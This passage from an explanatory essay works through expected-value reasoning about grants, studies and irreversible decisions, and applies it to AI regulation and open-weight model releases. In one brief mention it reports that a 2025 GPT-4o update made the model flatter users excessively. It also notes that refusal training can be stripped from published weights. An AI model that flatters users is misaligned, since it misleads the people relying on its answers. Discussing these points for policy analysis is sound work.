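The expected value of an instalment is 0.5 × 10 − 0.3 × 2 − 0.2 × 4 = 3.6. If results from a conclusive study of the first group are available before the second payment, the funder can withhold the second instalment if the milestone is invalid, which raises that instalment's expected value to 0.5 × 10 = 5.

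| Plan | First instalment | Second instalment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay both without a study | 3.6 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| Pay the first, then decide | 3.6 | 5.0 | 8.6 |
| Pay nothing until someone else's study reports | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The study adds 8.6 − 7.2 = 1.4, which is the expected loss it avoids (0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 4), so the funder should pay up to 1.4 for it. Waiting for proof would be the worst of the three plans because it gives up a first instalment that is probably worthwhile.

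A study that is only fairly reliable is worth little. The value falls from 1.4 for a study that always gives the right verdict to 0.76 for one that is right 90% of the time, and to 0.12 at 80%. Below about 78% the study is worth nothing, because the second instalment would still be worth paying after a bad result. Before commissioning a study, the funder should therefore ask whether any result would change the decision. With six companies in the comparison, there may well be no such result.

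A study is also worth less if its result comes late. If the grantee has already spent half of the second instalment by then, even a conclusive study is worth at most 0.7.

Studies are worth more when the funder doubts that the milestone is valid. Suppose the probabilities are 0.2 that it is valid, 0.5 that it is empty and 0.3 that it is harmful. Each instalment then has an expected value of −0.2, so the funder should refuse the grant if there will be no study. With a conclusive study, the funder pays the second instalment only if the milestone proves valid. The first instalment still loses 0.2 on average, but the second is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2, for a total of 1.8. The grant is then worth making as an experiment if the study costs less than 1.8.

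All of this depends on probabilities and values that the funder made up. Writing them down is still useful, because a colleague can dispute the 0.2 for harm more easily than a general impression that the grant is promising.

### Decisions that are hard to reverse

In the grant example, the harm stops when the payments stop. Withdrawing a drug is roughly similar. It can't bring back patients who have died, but doctors stop prescribing the drug and no new patients are harmed.

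An AI company can likewise withdraw a model that runs on its own computers. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users excessively, and began to restore the previous version within days. But if a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can keep a copy. The company cannot recall those copies if later evidence shows that the safety score was misleading.

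Suppose a harmful first instalment in the original example does permanent damage of H instead of 4. Paying the first instalment and then deciding is worth 5 − 0.6 − 0.2H + 5, or 9.4 − 0.2H. Waiting for someone else's study is still worth 5, so acting early is better only if H is below 22. With permanent damage of 30, acting early is worth 3.4, and the funder should wait, even though it still thinks harm is the least likely of the three possibilities.

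A developer can sometimes make the first step reversible. It could offer a model through its own service, measure the outcomes, and publish the weights only if the outcomes are good. This would catch some problems, but people with the weights can remove the model's refusal training, so good behaviour in the service may not predict what they will do with the model. For abilities such as helping someone make a virus, the developer would need evidence about the model with its safeguards removed.

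Laws are somewhere in between, because legislators can repeal them but often don't get around to it. The US limit on computer exports stayed in force for years after cheap clusters had made it pointless. If a law has an expiry date, it ends unless legislators vote to renew it.

A useful law with an expiry date might lapse because the legislature is deadlocked, or because companies withheld the data that would have shown it was working. To guard against the second case, the law could provide for an automatic extension when a company has obstructed the study. Some effects would also outlast the law. If a rule drives small developers out of business, they may not return when it expires.

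### How much evidence to demand before acting

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that too high a standard of evidence can cause harm. Some risks are hard to document before they occur, so a government that acts only on documented harm will neglect them. They also point out that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation, as tobacco companies did in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies around 1990. Like Bommasani and colleagues, they want early AI rules to produce evidence.

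The grant example supports part of this argument, because the funder who waited for proof did worse than the one who acted and kept checking, and would have done worse still if no study had ever been possible. Someone who demands clinical-trial-level evidence that a safety measure reduces the risk of global catastrophe would have to reject every measure, including good ones.

The FDA's experience is a reason for caution about expecting evidence to follow. The FDA has legal power over companies, a clear final outcome and thousands of patients to study, yet about half of the confirmatory studies in one large sample were late. AI regulators will usually have weaker powers and fewer cases to compare. If a government adopts a rule on the promise of later evidence, it should fund and start the study at the same time, or the evidence may never come.

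The amount of evidence required should also depend on how much harm the decision could do. A law that requires companies to report serious incidents costs relatively little, is fairly easy to repeal and produces data researchers need, so plausibility and a good study plan may be enough. A law that banned a whole type of model would need more evidence, because it could block useful products and drive research elsewhere. Supporters of a ban could reply that delay is also irreversible if the model would cause a catastrophe. That disagreement is mostly about how large and how likely the harms are on each side, and a general rule about standards of evidence won't settle it.

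Casper and his co-authors argue for earlier safety rules, but their reasoning doesn't extend to earlier releases. A company that wants to publish a model's weights because of a good safety score is, like a drug manufacturer, asking the public to accept a risk before anyone has confirmed that the product is safe. A regulator could, without contradiction, require incident reports on limited evidence and still refuse to accept the safety score as grounds for release.
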